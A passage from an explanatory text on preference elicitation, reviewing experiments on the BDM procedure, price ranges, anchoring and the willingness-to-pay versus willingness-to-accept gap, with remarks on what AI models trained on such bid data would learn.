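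The friend is in effect running the BDM procedure, with the shop's unknown price in place of a random draw. Suppose the grocery never charges more than $1.50. Anyone who answers $1.50 or more gets the beer, so they have no reason to work out whether it is worth $2.65 or $4 to them. At the hotel the beer might cost $2 or $3, so the exact figure matters and people think harder. On this account, an answer of $1.50 for the grocery is only a lower limit on what the beer is worth to them.

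Thaler's own explanation was that people dislike paying more than seems fair for where the beer is sold, which is a form of reference-dependence. The two accounts predict the same answers on the beach but different behaviour if the grocery unexpectedly charges $2. People who just hadn't thought further would buy the beer, while those who felt cheated might refuse.

The effort account does not easily explain the results of repeated bidding. Tymula and colleagues had people bid for the same three goods, including a backpack, over dozens of rounds with feedback. The effect of the announced prices did not weaken, even though participants had plenty of opportunity to decide what each good was worth.

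### What a changed bid can mean

The person in the earlier example bids $4.40 for a mug when prices run up to $10 and $6.40 when they run up to $20. If an AI agent finds the mug in a shop for $4.10, whether it should buy the mug depends on what explains these two bids.

| Why the bid rises | Kind of effect | Value of the mug in the shop | Buy at $4.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices suggest a better mug | preference | depends on what the shop's price suggests | unclear |
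| They think carefully at the narrower range, but give a first guess of $6.40 at the wider one | economy of effort | $4.40 | yes |
| They know the mug is worth $4 to them, but the middle of the range pulls their bid upward | mistake | $4.00 | no |

A buyer who hates paying more than expected is hard to place in the table. They might bid more at the wider price range because a high price would no longer shock them. The bid reflects a real preference, but that preference is partly about how the price compares with the announced prices. In a shop with no announced prices, that part of the bid is an elicitation artifact, even though the buyer made no mistake.

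Saving effort is also hard to separate from making a mistake, because understanding the rules takes effort too. *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives* (2022) models people who need mental effort to understand the procedure's incentives better. It predicts that making the incentives easier to understand reduces mistakes more reliably than raising the rewards, and its experimental evidence is consistent with its predictions. With 25 cents at stake, a person could reasonably decide not to reread the instructions. A game form misconception, such as treating the stated price as the price one will pay, may therefore persist partly because correcting it is worth so little.

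An AI model fitted only to prices and bids could predict both bids perfectly without distinguishing whether people were saving effort or making a mistake. Knowing how long each person thought could help to separate these explanations, but the model doesn't have that information.

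## Experiments in which the true value is known

A buyer who bids more for a mug when the announced prices are higher may have decided that the mug is better. But a card that the experimenter will exchange for $3 is worth $3 whatever prices are announced. If changing the announced prices changes the price people state for the card, the difference is an elicitation artifact.

Testing a procedure with a card of known value is like checking a kitchen scale with a known weight. If the scale reads 1.2 kilograms for a one-kilogram weight, a second weight is needed to identify the kind of error. A reading of 2.2 kilograms for a two-kilogram weight means the scale adds a fixed 200 grams, while a reading of 2.4 means it overstates every weight by a fifth. Experimenters can likewise change the card's value and keep the procedure, or keep the card and change the procedure.

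### A card worth $2

Cason and Plott gave students a card worth $2 and asked what price they would sell it back for. The students wrote a price on the front, then turned the card over and removed tape that hid a randomly drawn price. Under the BDM rules, they either sold the card at the drawn price or redeemed it for $2. Only 16.7% asked for an amount within 5 cents of $2 in the first round, and 31.1% did in a second round.

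Cason and Plott argued that the errors were not just random. Some students seemed to think they would receive the price they had written, as in a first-price auction, where the winner trades at their own price. After the tape was removed, some of them said they should be paid amounts consistent with this misunderstanding.

This game form misconception gives people a reason to ask for too much, and makes their answers depend on the price range. Suppose the card is worth *v* and the hidden price is uniform from zero to *R*. A seller who asks for *b* keeps the card with probability *b*/*R*. If they believe that they will otherwise receive *b*, they expect to earn

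*v*·*b*/*R* + *b*·(1 − *b*/*R*)

which is highest at *b* = (*v* + *R*)/2. For the $2 card, that is $3 if prices run up to $4 and $5 if they run up to $8. The asking price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of range, although the seller knows exactly what the card is worth. An economist who saw only the answers might conclude that the range had changed the seller's preferences. Cason and Plott's point was that a mistake about the rules can produce data of the kind that others cite as evidence for framing effects.

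### Testing the first-price explanation

Cason and Plott acknowledged that people might misunderstand the procedure in other ways. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, repeated the experiment and got even fewer correct answers, 7.9% in the first round and 13.5% in the second. They then compared answers under the BDM rules with those in a first-price auction. People who do badly in the BDM procedure because they mistake it for a first-price auction should do well in a real one.

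When the two tasks appeared side by side, with a warning that they were different, people still treated them as the same. This suggests that they were confused about the rules, but the first-price misconception could not account for their answers in both tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Courty, Bull and colleagues, 2017), concludes that at least some other misconceptions must be involved.

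*Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2019) looked for the misconception in 269 students in Athens. Each student had a card worth €5 and faced prices of up to €8. About half sold the card under the BDM rules, where the best answer is €5, and the rest sold it in a first-price auction, where the best answer is €6.50. While deciding, some students had to remember one letter and others six.

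When students had one letter to remember, 15% of their answers under the BDM rules were within 20 cents of €5 and 2% were within 26 cents of €6.50. With six letters, the figures were 5% and 11%. Drichoutis and Nayga concluded that the students under load were close to guessing, and they found no evidence of a first-price misconception. Random choices between zero and €8 would fall in the first range 5% of the time and in the second 6.5% of the time. The 11% is only 15 answers out of 140, and guessing would give about nine, so the increase is weak evidence that the extra load brought on the misconception. Students who did better on a reasoning test were less affected by the load.

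The largest test is by Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*. They fitted a statistical model to 15,450 answers from 2,575 people, and it attributed only 3.8% of the answers to the first-price misconception. This may understate how often people misread the rules. The model identifies people who choose sensibly under the wrong rules, so it could miss someone who expects to receive their own price and just adds a dollar to be safe. Participants had also worked through examples and comprehension questions, with an explanation after each wrong answer, and this may have corrected the misconception in some of them. Errors were still common, with only 31% of answers within 10% of the card's value.

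### Changing the range, the value and the payment

In that experiment, each person priced a $1 card and a $3 card under three ranges of offers, in random order. The table gives the average asking prices that the regression implies for people who were certain to be paid for one randomly chosen round.

| Card's value | Offers up to $4 | Offers up to $5 | Offers up to $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.48 | $1.67 | $1.90 |
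| $3 | $2.71 | $2.92 | $3.17 |

An extra dollar of range adds 19 to 25 cents to the average. An extra dollar of value adds 62 to 64 cents, although it would add a full dollar if people answered truthfully. These sellers therefore gave their own value an average weight of 0.62 to 0.64, which is close to the invented figure of 0.6 for *a* in the earlier mug formula.

Drichoutis and colleagues report that people were more accurate about the more valuable card. This result depends partly on measuring error as a percentage of the card's value. With offers up to $4, the typical error was 62% for the $1 card and 19% for the $3 card, but in money that is 62 cents and 56 cents. With offers up to $6, the more valuable card had a clearer advantage, with an average error of 68 cents compared with $1.02 for the less valuable card.

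Paying people according to their answers made almost no difference to their accuracy. Some people were certain to be paid, others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance, and one group knew that the money was hypothetical. The average error was 51% of the card's value with certain payment and 55% with none. It also didn't matter whether the experimenters paid for one round or for all six. So when people's answers are compared with an AI's forecast, paying for those answers will not necessarily make them more accurate.

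Paying participants could still matter in other experiments. The paid participants here had little more at stake than the unpaid ones, since by the expected-loss formula, asking for $1 too much when offers run up to $6 costs about 8 cents on average. People also have little reason to exaggerate how much they value a $3 card, whereas someone answering a hypothetical question about a charity's calendar might want to seem generous.

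Changing the procedure had a larger effect. In a second experiment, groups of four people offered to sell their cards, and the person with the lowest offer sold at the second-lowest price. Answering truthfully is still the best strategy, but the price depends on other people's offers instead of a random draw. The average error fell from 52% of the card's value to 17%, and people now asked for slightly too little on average. Drichoutis and colleagues suspect that people respond differently when the uncertainty comes from other people. It is also possible that the error fell because an auction needs no announced price distribution, which may have influenced people's answers in the first experiment. The second experiment changed both things at once, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

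The payment scheme did affect choices in their third experiment, where 610 people chose between pairs of lotteries. When both options were risky, people who were paid for one randomly chosen decision took the safer option 24% of the time, while those paid for every decision took it 33% to 36% of the time. When one option was a certain sum, the scheme had no clear effect. Lottery choices have no correct answer, so these results don't show which scheme measured people's real preferences more accurately.

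### How far the range can move an answer

The ranges in the card experiment differed by only $2. Horlick and colleagues varied the range much more, asking people to price a $3 card when offers ran up to $4, $6 and $12. The average asking price was about $2.68 with the narrowest range, $3.41 with the middle one and $5.45 with the widest, a rise of about 35 cents for each extra dollar of range. An AI model that forecast $5.45 for the widest range would predict the average answer exactly but overstate the card's value by $2.45.

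The first-price misconception cannot explain these averages by itself. People who hold it should never ask for less than the card is worth, yet the average with the narrowest range is below $3. If some people held the misconception and everyone else answered truthfully, about 27% would have to hold it to produce the middle average and 54% to produce the highest, but the share should not double, because the same people gave all three answers.

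The difficulty is that other explanations fit very well. Under the "common pull" account in the table, everyone gives the card's value a weight of 0.43 and is pulled toward a point 61% of the way up the range. Under the "mixed group" account, 30% of people answer truthfully, 25% hold the first-price misconception and 45% pick an amount at random.

| Highest offer | Observed average | Common pull | Mixed group | First-price misconception only |
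|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.68 | $2.68 | $2.68 | $3.50 |
| $6 | $3.41 | $3.38 | $3.38 | $4.50 |
| $12 | $5.45 | $5.46 | $5.48 | $7.50 |

Both accounts are illustrations with numbers chosen to match the averages, so their good fit is not evidence that either is true. But they differ in how an analyst should treat individual answers. Under a common pull, an analyst could correct everyone's answer in the same way. In the mixed group, that correction would make the answers of the 30% who had told the truth wrong, and no correction could recover the true values of those who had guessed. An analyst would have to look at individual answers to tell the two accounts apart, because the mixed group should produce a large cluster at exactly $3.

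Horlick and colleagues planned a second experiment for February 2026 that would keep the range at $0 to $12 but change the card's value to $3, $6 or $9. Seventy-five people would price all three cards after answering 11 comprehension questions correctly. The researchers predicted that prices would shift away from the ends of the range, so people would ask too much for the $3 card, about the right amount for the $6 card and too little for the $9 card.

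The $9 card is the most informative of the three. Someone with the first-price misconception should ask $10.50 for it, so an average below $9 would show that something else was lowering answers. But we could not use the experiment's averages to distinguish a common pull from a mixed group, because with the numbers above, both accounts predict about $6.75 for the $6 card and just over $8 for the $9 card.

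### What the answers still reveal about value

Even poor answers can carry a lot of information about value. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 participants in a Potsdam laboratory a virtual object to sell, with offers between zero and 100 units of experimental money. The object was worth 30 units for half of them and 60 for the other half. The instructions were short and had no examples.

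Only 4 of 75 people gave the best answer for the cheaper object, and only 10 of 75 did for the more expensive one. But the average asking price was 54 units for the cheaper object and 73 for the more expensive one, so the procedure clearly reflected the difference in value. Späth concludes that researchers can use it to compare goods, but shouldn't rely on it to find the exact value of a single good when the instructions are this brief.

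The average answers ranked the objects correctly but understated the difference between them. The true values differed by 30 units and the averages by only 19, which is 63% of the true difference and close to what Drichoutis and colleagues found with cards. An AI model trained on such answers could learn which of two products people value more on average, but still underestimate how much more they would pay for it.

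Comparing individuals is riskier because each person priced only one object and the answers varied widely within each group. One object was worth twice as much as the other, but if the answers were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen seller of the less valuable object would still ask for more than a randomly chosen seller of the more valuable one about a fifth of the time.

Späth's results fit the first-price explanation better than the other results do. The most common price for the more expensive object was 80 units, which is what someone with the misconception should ask. For the cheaper object they should ask for 65, but the most common prices were 50 and 60. The average prices for both objects would fit if about two thirds of the sellers held the misconception and the rest were truthful, but then a third of the answers should have been correct, and far fewer were. People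 who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to give the best answer. Späth takes this as a sign that misunderstanding causes some of the errors, though careful people may also read more slowly.

Errors on this scale don't seem inevitable. Späth mentions a field experiment in Uganda in which Burchardi and colleagues classed about 86% of bids as rational. Such a large gap between studies is a reason to test each procedure with known values before using it, rather than rely on an error rate from another study.

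### From cards to ordinary goods

The experimenter tells people exactly what a card is worth, so they don't have to imagine using it, judge its quality or work out how much they like it. This makes cards good for detecting mistakes about the procedure, but experiments with cards leave out everything that might make a preference uncertain or constructed. The price range may therefore influence people more when they price a mug. It could also influence them less, if they have often bought mugs but have never sold a card in an experiment.

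All the card experiments described here also asked people to sell, while the mug experiment asked them to buy. The same misconception affects buyers differently. A buyer who values the mug at *v*, bids *b* and wrongly expects to pay that bid will expect to gain *v* − *b* if they get the mug. When prices are uniform from zero to *R*, their chance of getting it is *b*/*R*, so their expected gain is (*v* − *b*)·*b*/*R*. This is highest at *b* = *v*/2, whatever *R* is. A buyer with this misconception who values the mug at $4 would therefore maximize their expected gain by bidding $2, whether prices run up to $10 or $20.

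If the experimenter makes high prices more likely without changing the range, the same mistaken buyer should bid more than $2, because a low bid now has less chance of winning. But they should never bid more than the $4 the mug is worth to them. A first-price misconception could therefore produce some of the rise in bids for a mug, but not bids above its value. Researchers can check directly whether bids are above that value only if they know what it is.

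## Experiments that change price ranges and anchors for ordinary goods

With ordinary goods, researchers can only change part of the procedure, such as the announced prices, and see whether the answers change.

In an early experiment, Bohm, Linden and Sonnegard (1997, *Eliciting Reservation Prices*) gave people a card good for 30 litres of petrol and used the BDM procedure to find the lowest price at which they would sell it back. People asked for significantly more when the highest possible offer was higher. Petrol stations display their prices, so uncertainty about the card's market value can't easily explain the difference.

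Bohm and colleagues also compared these answers with prices from a market in which sellers had good reason to state their true minimum. Two ways of setting the highest offer gave average asking prices that matched the market. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, a later chapter on this work, warns that other studies may have produced biased estimates if their highest offers were clearly above what any real buyer would consider paying. The warning is sensible, but following it requires a rough idea of the item's value, which is what experimenters are trying to measure.

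### One mug and two price distributions

Mazar and colleagues kept the price range fixed and changed how likely each price was. The experimenter showed 60 students on a campus a travel mug and did not tell them that shops sold it for $4.99. Two graphs showed different distributions of prices from $1 to $10. One gave a 50% chance of a $1 price, the other gave a 50% chance of a $10 price, and both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other prices.

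All the students saw both graphs, and each tossed a coin to decide which distribution would apply. Forty tossed the coin first and then stated one bid, for the distribution it selected. The other 20 stated a bid for each distribution before tossing the coin. The table gives the average bids from this experiment and two follow-ups.

| Item and way of asking | Low price likely | High price likely | Difference |
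|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, one bid | $2.42 | $5.08 | $2.66 |
| Mug, a bid for each distribution | $3.09 | $3.44 | $0.35 |
| $15 gift certificate, usual question | $5.24 | $8.48 | $3.24 |
| $15 gift certificate, guided deliberation | $5.65 | $6.28 | $0.63 |
| Chocolates, usual question | $3.75 | $6.85 | $3.10 |
| Chocolates, guided deliberation | $5.18 | $6.11 | $0.93 |

The coin toss tests whether buyers sensibly take high prices as a sign of quality. These students had seen both distributions and tossed the coin themselves, so they knew that the prices they faced gave no information about the mug. Students who stated a single bid still bid more than twice as much when the high price was likely.

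Of the 20 students who stated two bids, 11 bid the same under both price distributions, seven bid more under the high-price distribution and two bid less. If people really enjoyed a mug more when high prices were likely, and knew it, these students should have bid more under the high-price distribution. Mazar and colleagues conclude that the prices mainly distract people from the benefit of owning the mug, and speculate that people concentrate on getting a good deal.

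This conclusion is plausible but not certain. People who write two bids side by side may make them match to look consistent, or may not foresee how the prices will affect them. Mazar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and also that they can't tell from their design which bids are closest to what the mug is worth to people. The two bids differed by 35 cents on average, but with only 20 people and widely varying bids, the true average difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 74 cents to a rise of $1.44.

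The contrast between the two groups is better supported. The published test counts the 20 students who bid twice as 40 people, but accounting for the pairing, using the published standard deviations, makes the contrast slightly stronger.

A first-price misconception, where buyers think they will pay their own bid, doesn't explain these results well. Such buyers should bid $1 when a price of $1 is likely. When $10 is likely, they should bid halfway between $1 and what the mug is worth to them, so the average bid of $5.08 would mean that students valued a $4.99 mug at about $9. The misconception should also have produced a large gap between the two bids of students who bid twice.

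### Asking people to think again

In the second experiment, 79 students bid for a $15 Amazon gift certificate. The most likely price, with a probability of about a third, was $1 for some students and $20 for others. Half the students stated the most they would pay. The others wrote down a reasonable estimate, considered whether it was too high, too low or just right, and revised it until they were satisfied. Mazar and colleagues reasoned that careful thought shouldn't remove a real preference but might remove a distraction. The gap in bids between the two price distributions was $3.24 among students who only stated a maximum and 63 cents among those who revised their estimates. The researchers found a similar pattern with 79 people bidding for a box of Godiva chocolates.

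This evidence is weaker than that from the mug. The difference between the two ways of asking about the certificate was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .073). Mazar and colleagues do not report this test for the chocolates, but their averages and standard deviations suggest a *p*-value of nearly .2. The 63-cent gap is such an imprecise estimate that the true effect among students who deliberated could be as large as $2.50.

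Most of the students whose revisions the experimenters tracked kept their first estimate, so whatever reduced the gap probably happened before they wrote anything down. They may have thought harder because they expected to check their answer. The word "reasonable" might also have led them to think about an ordinary price instead of the graph in front of them.

It is also unclear whether deliberation made the answers more accurate. A $15 certificate is worth nearly $15 to anyone who often shops at Amazon, but the students who deliberated bid about $6 on average, some 90 cents less than the others. Mazar and colleagues note that people usually bid low when an experimenter approaches them with something they weren't planning to buy. Some students may also have wrongly expected to pay their own bid. A buyer who expected this and valued the certificate at $15 should bid $3 when $1 is the most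 likely price, and $7 or $8 when $20 is. Without deliberation, the average bids in these two conditions were $5.24 and $8.48. The guided questions did nothing to correct this misunderstanding, so it can't easily explain why the gap shrank with deliberation, but it might help explain why the bids stayed so low.

### Learning the prices from sellers

Shoppers rarely see a graph of prices, so a third experiment had 190 students learn prices from experience. All but a control group saw 50 sellers one after another, each offering a $5 Amazon certificate. In the cheap market, 26 of the sellers charged $1, and in the expensive market, 26 charged $5. After going through the sellers twice, students in the cheap market bid over 60 cents less than those in the expensive one.

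The difference also appeared in direct choices. On the second pass, some students said yes or no to each seller, knowing that one randomly chosen decision might count. Among those who accepted at least one offer, the highest price they accepted averaged $2.10 in the cheap market and $2.74 in the expensive one. The evidence is weaker when the analysis includes students who refused every offer (*p* = .083). Still, the result suggests that yes-or-no questions don't fully remove the influence of other prices.

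The control group, which saw no sellers, bid about as much as students from the expensive market, so the low prices seem to have pulled bids down while the high ones had little effect. This may be because students followed a habit from ordinary shopping. In a real market full of $1 sellers, it makes sense to refuse $2.50 and try the next seller. But in this experiment, a student who refused $2.50 for a certificate worth more to them missed a bargain if that seller was chosen. An AI model that predicted the refusal might have learned the habit correctly and still underestimate what the certificate was worth to the student.

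A footnote describes a follow-up with 50-cent certificates as a replication, but the averages it reports show the opposite of the main result. Students accepted prices up to 37 cents on average after seeing mostly low prices, and up to 29 cents after seeing mostly high ones. Either the footnote swaps the labels or the follow-up contradicts the main result.

### Many bids from the same people

Practice did not weaken the effect in the experiment by Tymula and colleagues. Their 27 participants had all passed a comprehension test, and each bid in about 140 rounds for a backpack, an iPod or a pair of headphones. In each round, one price from $1 to $50 had a 51% chance of coming up, and each of the other prices had a 1% chance.

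Over all rounds, bids rose by only 9 cents for each extra dollar of the likeliest price. When that price was within $3.35 of a person's usual bid for the item, bids rose by 41 cents per dollar. Even the 41-cent figure may describe few people well, because some bids rose almost dollar for dollar with the likeliest price, while others did not change with it. The effect was statistically significant for at least one item in 44% of people, and many of them showed it for one item but not another.

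Tymula and colleagues suggest that people raise their bids to match a likely price if doing so costs little. Suppose headphones are worth $20 to someone and the likeliest price is $22. Raising the bid from $20 to $22 increases the chance of buying them from 20% to 72% and, by the standard calculation, costs about $1.03 on average. If the likeliest price is $40, matching it costs $12.10, so few people would do it.

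The same calculation shows that a lowered bid is much harder to interpret. If the most likely price is $18, a person who values the headphones at $20 loses only 1 cent on average by bidding $18, which hardly anyone would notice.

The instructions described the most likely price as one of two prices "in our store", so some people may have treated each round as an offer at that price and typed the same number to accept it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they knowingly gave up a dollar for a better chance of getting the headphones. Anyone who did make that trade may not have been making a mistake, since the headphones were arguably worth $22 to them.

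Urbancic (2012), in *Essays in Methodology*, had 69 people each bid on a certificate for a dozen cookies in 20 rounds, which used 14 different price distributions. The bids of 36 people were significantly related to the median price. Thirty-one of them bid more when prices were higher, and five bid less. At least three of those five explained that they cut their bids, often to zero, when prices were high because they didn't want to risk paying so much. Only nine people ended with the same bid in every round.

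Some of this variation could occur even if people's valuations were fixed. In half of the distributions the lowest price was $5, so someone who valued the cookies at $4 had no reason to care whether they bid zero or $4.90. But Urbancic also compared distributions that covered the same range, and in five of six comparisons, average bids were significantly higher when high prices were more likely.

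When asked afterwards how they had decided what to bid, eleven people said they had deliberately aimed at the mean, the median, the most likely price or a similar feature of the distribution. Urbancic suspects they took the changing graphs as a hint that their bids were supposed to change. These bids would be some of the easiest for an AI model to predict, because it could just calculate the median, but they would be among the least informative about how much people like cookies.

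Half of the participants had received longer instructions with a worked example. Among them, the effect of moving probability within a fixed range disappeared, but their most common bid in every round was zero. Only four people said they disliked cookies. All were in this group, and three of them later said the certificate had been worth $3 or $5 to them. Urbancic worries that people who understand the procedure better may use that knowledge to opt out of it, which would make their bids more stable but less accurate.

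### When a likely high price lowers bids

Vassilopoulos, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018), in *Loss Aversion, Expectations and Anchoring in the BDM Mechanism*, found the opposite of the earlier mug result. They had 300 students in Athens value a mug that carried their university's logo and wasn't sold in any shop. The four groups in the table received different price distributions. The table omits a fifth group, which answered a differently worded question.

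| Possible prices | Most a buyer could pay | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €6, all equally likely | €6 | €2.14 |
| Up to €6, with about half the probability on €6 | €6 | €1.76 |
| Up to €12, all equally likely, but any price above €6 reduced to €6 | €6 | €2.45 |
| Up to €12, all equally likely | €12 | €2.08 |

In the first two rows, students bid less when the highest price was more likely. Vassilopoulos and colleagues attribute this to expectations, arguing that students with less hope of getting the mug had less disappointment to avoid.

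Comparing the groups in the second and third rows separates this effect from anchoring. A given bid below €6 had the same chance of getting the mug in both groups, and nobody could pay more than €6. But the third-row group saw prices up to €12 and bid more.

In the ordinary BDM procedure, raising the top price both lowers the chance of getting the mug and shows people higher prices, as in the first and last rows. The average bid barely moved when the top price doubled. If the explanation above is right, the effects of these two changes roughly cancelled out. When Horlick and colleagues had people sell a $3 card, the same doubling raised the average asking price by about $2. An AI model trained on either experiment would therefore predict the other poorly.

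These differences are small compared with how much individual bids varied. A test based on ranks found a significant difference between the first two groups (*p* = .03), but a simple comparison of their averages would not. Mazar and colleagues found a large effect in the other direction, possibly because the displays differed. Their students saw a graph with a tall bar at the most likely price. The students in Athens looked up prices in a table, and as they moved a slider to choose a bid, the screen showed their chance of getting the mug. The graph may have drawn attention to a price, and the slider to the risk of missing out. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their training and in the mug.

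### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that people's social security numbers could strongly influence their bids, even though these numbers, unlike announced prices, have nothing to do with the products. In their experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including a computer keyboard and a box of chocolates. For each one, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could be used to decide a real sale.

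Students whose digits were in the top fifth bid an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball, and a rare wine more than an average one.

| Group by last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare wine bid divided by average wine bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.36 |
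| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | 1.55 |
| Third fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | 1.44 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.59 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.35 |

The top group bid more than three times as much as the bottom group for both wines, but the relation between the two prices was similar across groups. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. People's answers make sense relative to one another, although an irrelevant number influences their overall level.

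Their explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and their digits are 25. They could answer yes or no to a price of $25, so their answer is partly arbitrary. If they say yes, they have to bid at least $25 for the average wine, and more for the rare one, to stay consistent.

People might be unsure how much they value a wine because they haven't tasted it. To rule out this explanation, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant high-pitched sound and then asked for the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. Before naming a price, some of the 132 participants considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others considered one of 50 cents. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Everyone faced the same price distribution,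 so this difference came from the anchor. Both groups asked for more money to hear longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over nine trials.

In a further experiment with longer sounds, people's prices also depended on the order in which they priced the sounds. People asked for an average of $5.16 to hear ten minutes of noise if they priced that sound first, but $7.15 if they had already priced two shorter ones. They asked for $3.78 to hear 100 seconds of noise if they priced it first, but $2.01 if they priced it last. In both orders they asked for more to hear longer sounds, as a consistent person should.

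The same experiment used social security numbers as anchors, and people with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. Ariely and colleagues then had everyone rank five minutes of the sound among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or discovering that they had bought spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. It seems to have changed how people translated their dislike into money but not the dislike itself, which would make its effect on the price an elicitation artifact.

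The first anchor also had a lasting influence. Another group priced three different sounds, considering a new hypothetical payment before each one. The payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some people and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for others. For the third sound, people who had just considered 90 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had just considered 10 cents asked for 63. By then both groups had seen the same three numbers, so the order should not have mattered if people treated each number as useful information.

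In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. If so, even whether a person should pay or be paid for the experience can be arbitrary.

### How robust the effect of anchors is

The early estimates were probably too large. Each fifth of the social security experiment had only 11 students, so the threefold difference in wine bids comes from 22 people. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation and found only very weak effects on bids for ordinary goods and none on the valuation of lotteries.

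Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, studied the unpleasant sounds again and argued for caution about surprising first results in general. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, the researchers will announce 80 real effects and 45 false ones. More than a third of these announcements are wrong, even if everyone is honest and careful. If another team repeats all 125 experiments with the same error rates, about 64 real effects and two false ones will pass both tests.

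In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of how anchors affect buying and selling prices. They found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price people gave, smaller than in the early studies. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, and one of that size accounts for 9% of the variation in people's answers. An effect that large matters, but much of the remaining variation could still reflect how much people like the product.

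Anchors had a stronger effect when they weren't random, which suggests that people may partly be making sensible inferences from them. A shopper can learn something about a product from its suggested retail price, but not from their own social security number. Anchors influenced selling prices less than buying prices, and had less influence when they didn't fit the item. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference, as with the cards of known value.

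In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) point out that anchoring is much more consistent when people estimate facts than when they judge what goods are worth to them. In the classic experiment, people saw a number on a wheel of fortune before estimating how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Most people don't know the number of member countries, but they may know fairly well what they would pay for a bottle of wine.

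Anchoring may also depend on how people are asked for their valuations. In *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) asked 200 students in Norwich how much money they would need to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. Each student first considered a payment of 5 pence, 25 pence or £1.25, then answered 30 yes-or-no questions at different prices instead of naming an amount. The anchors had no significant effect. Tufano suspects the yes-or-no format was the reason, because people who don't have to produce a number may rely less on one they have just seen.

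But the students' answers did respond to market prices. The students traded in 32 small markets for six rounds, and after each round they saw their own market's price, which was the middle answer in their group. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in answers, about what random assignment would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, as answers became more similar within markets and more different between them.

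This is a problem for Plott's hypothesis that practice helps people discover their preferences. Random assignment should have given the markets similar averages, and if students were discovering what the drink was worth to them, those averages should have stayed similar. Instead, answers moved toward the price each group happened to produce. A researcher who studied just one market would have seen the answers settle and might have concluded that the students had learned their true preferences.

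Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures of how easily an anchor influences each person are unreliable. An analyst who used them to correct one customer's answers would be mostly guessing, though it may still be possible to estimate an anchor's average effect on a large group.

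### Predictable answers without a stable value

Random choices can produce a falling demand curve, in which fewer people buy as the price rises, although economists often take such a curve as a sign that people are acting on their preferences. As Ariely and colleagues mention, Gary Becker showed this in 1962 for consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. Random bids have the same effect. If everyone picks a random maximum between zero and $10, about 80% of people will buy at $2, 50% at $5 and 20% at $8. An AI model could predict these percentages almost perfectly even though nobody has a preference about the product.

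The wine bids followed a pattern from which a model could learn something useful. If it multiplies a group's mean bid for the average wine by 1.45, it predicts the group's mean bid for the rare wine to within $3 for all five groups in the table. It has learned that people prefer the rare wine and roughly how much more they will pay for it, but the level of its prediction comes from the bid for the average wine, which the social security numbers had already influenced.

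The usual way of testing a model would not reveal this. If a developer trained it on some of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, it would predict well because all of a person's answers followed the same anchor. If the data didn't include the social security numbers, the model would probably treat students with high numbers as willing to spend more. An AI agent relying on its forecasts might then buy the rare wine at $30 for a typical student in the top group but not for one in the bottom group.

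Checking the forecasts again a month later might not show whether the model learned preferences or the effect of the anchor. According to Ariely and colleagues, people remember their earlier decisions and try to be consistent with them. A student who agreed to pay $28 for an average wine may keep paying about that much, so the model's forecasts could remain accurate for a long time even though two digits of a social security number influenced the original price.

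## The gap between selling prices and buying prices

Researchers can easily avoid showing people an arbitrary number before asking for a price, but it is harder to avoid making them buyers or sellers. Sellers usually ask for more than buyers offer. Economists often call this gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) the endowment effect, although some use that name only for one disputed explanation, that owning a thing makes people value it more.

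### Why the gap should be small for a mug

Standard theory allows for some gap, because people can pay only what they have but can ask for any amount. Suppose a person's well-being is the logarithm of their money, plus a fixed amount if they have a particular item. If they have *M* dollars, their two prices for the item are related by

WTA = WTP/(1 − WTP/*M*)

Someone with $1,000 who would pay $4 for a mug should therefore be willing to sell it for $4.02. If the same person would pay $900 for a medical treatment, they should want $9,000 to go without it. The gap between the two prices is an income effect, which matters only when the item is worth a large share of what the person has.

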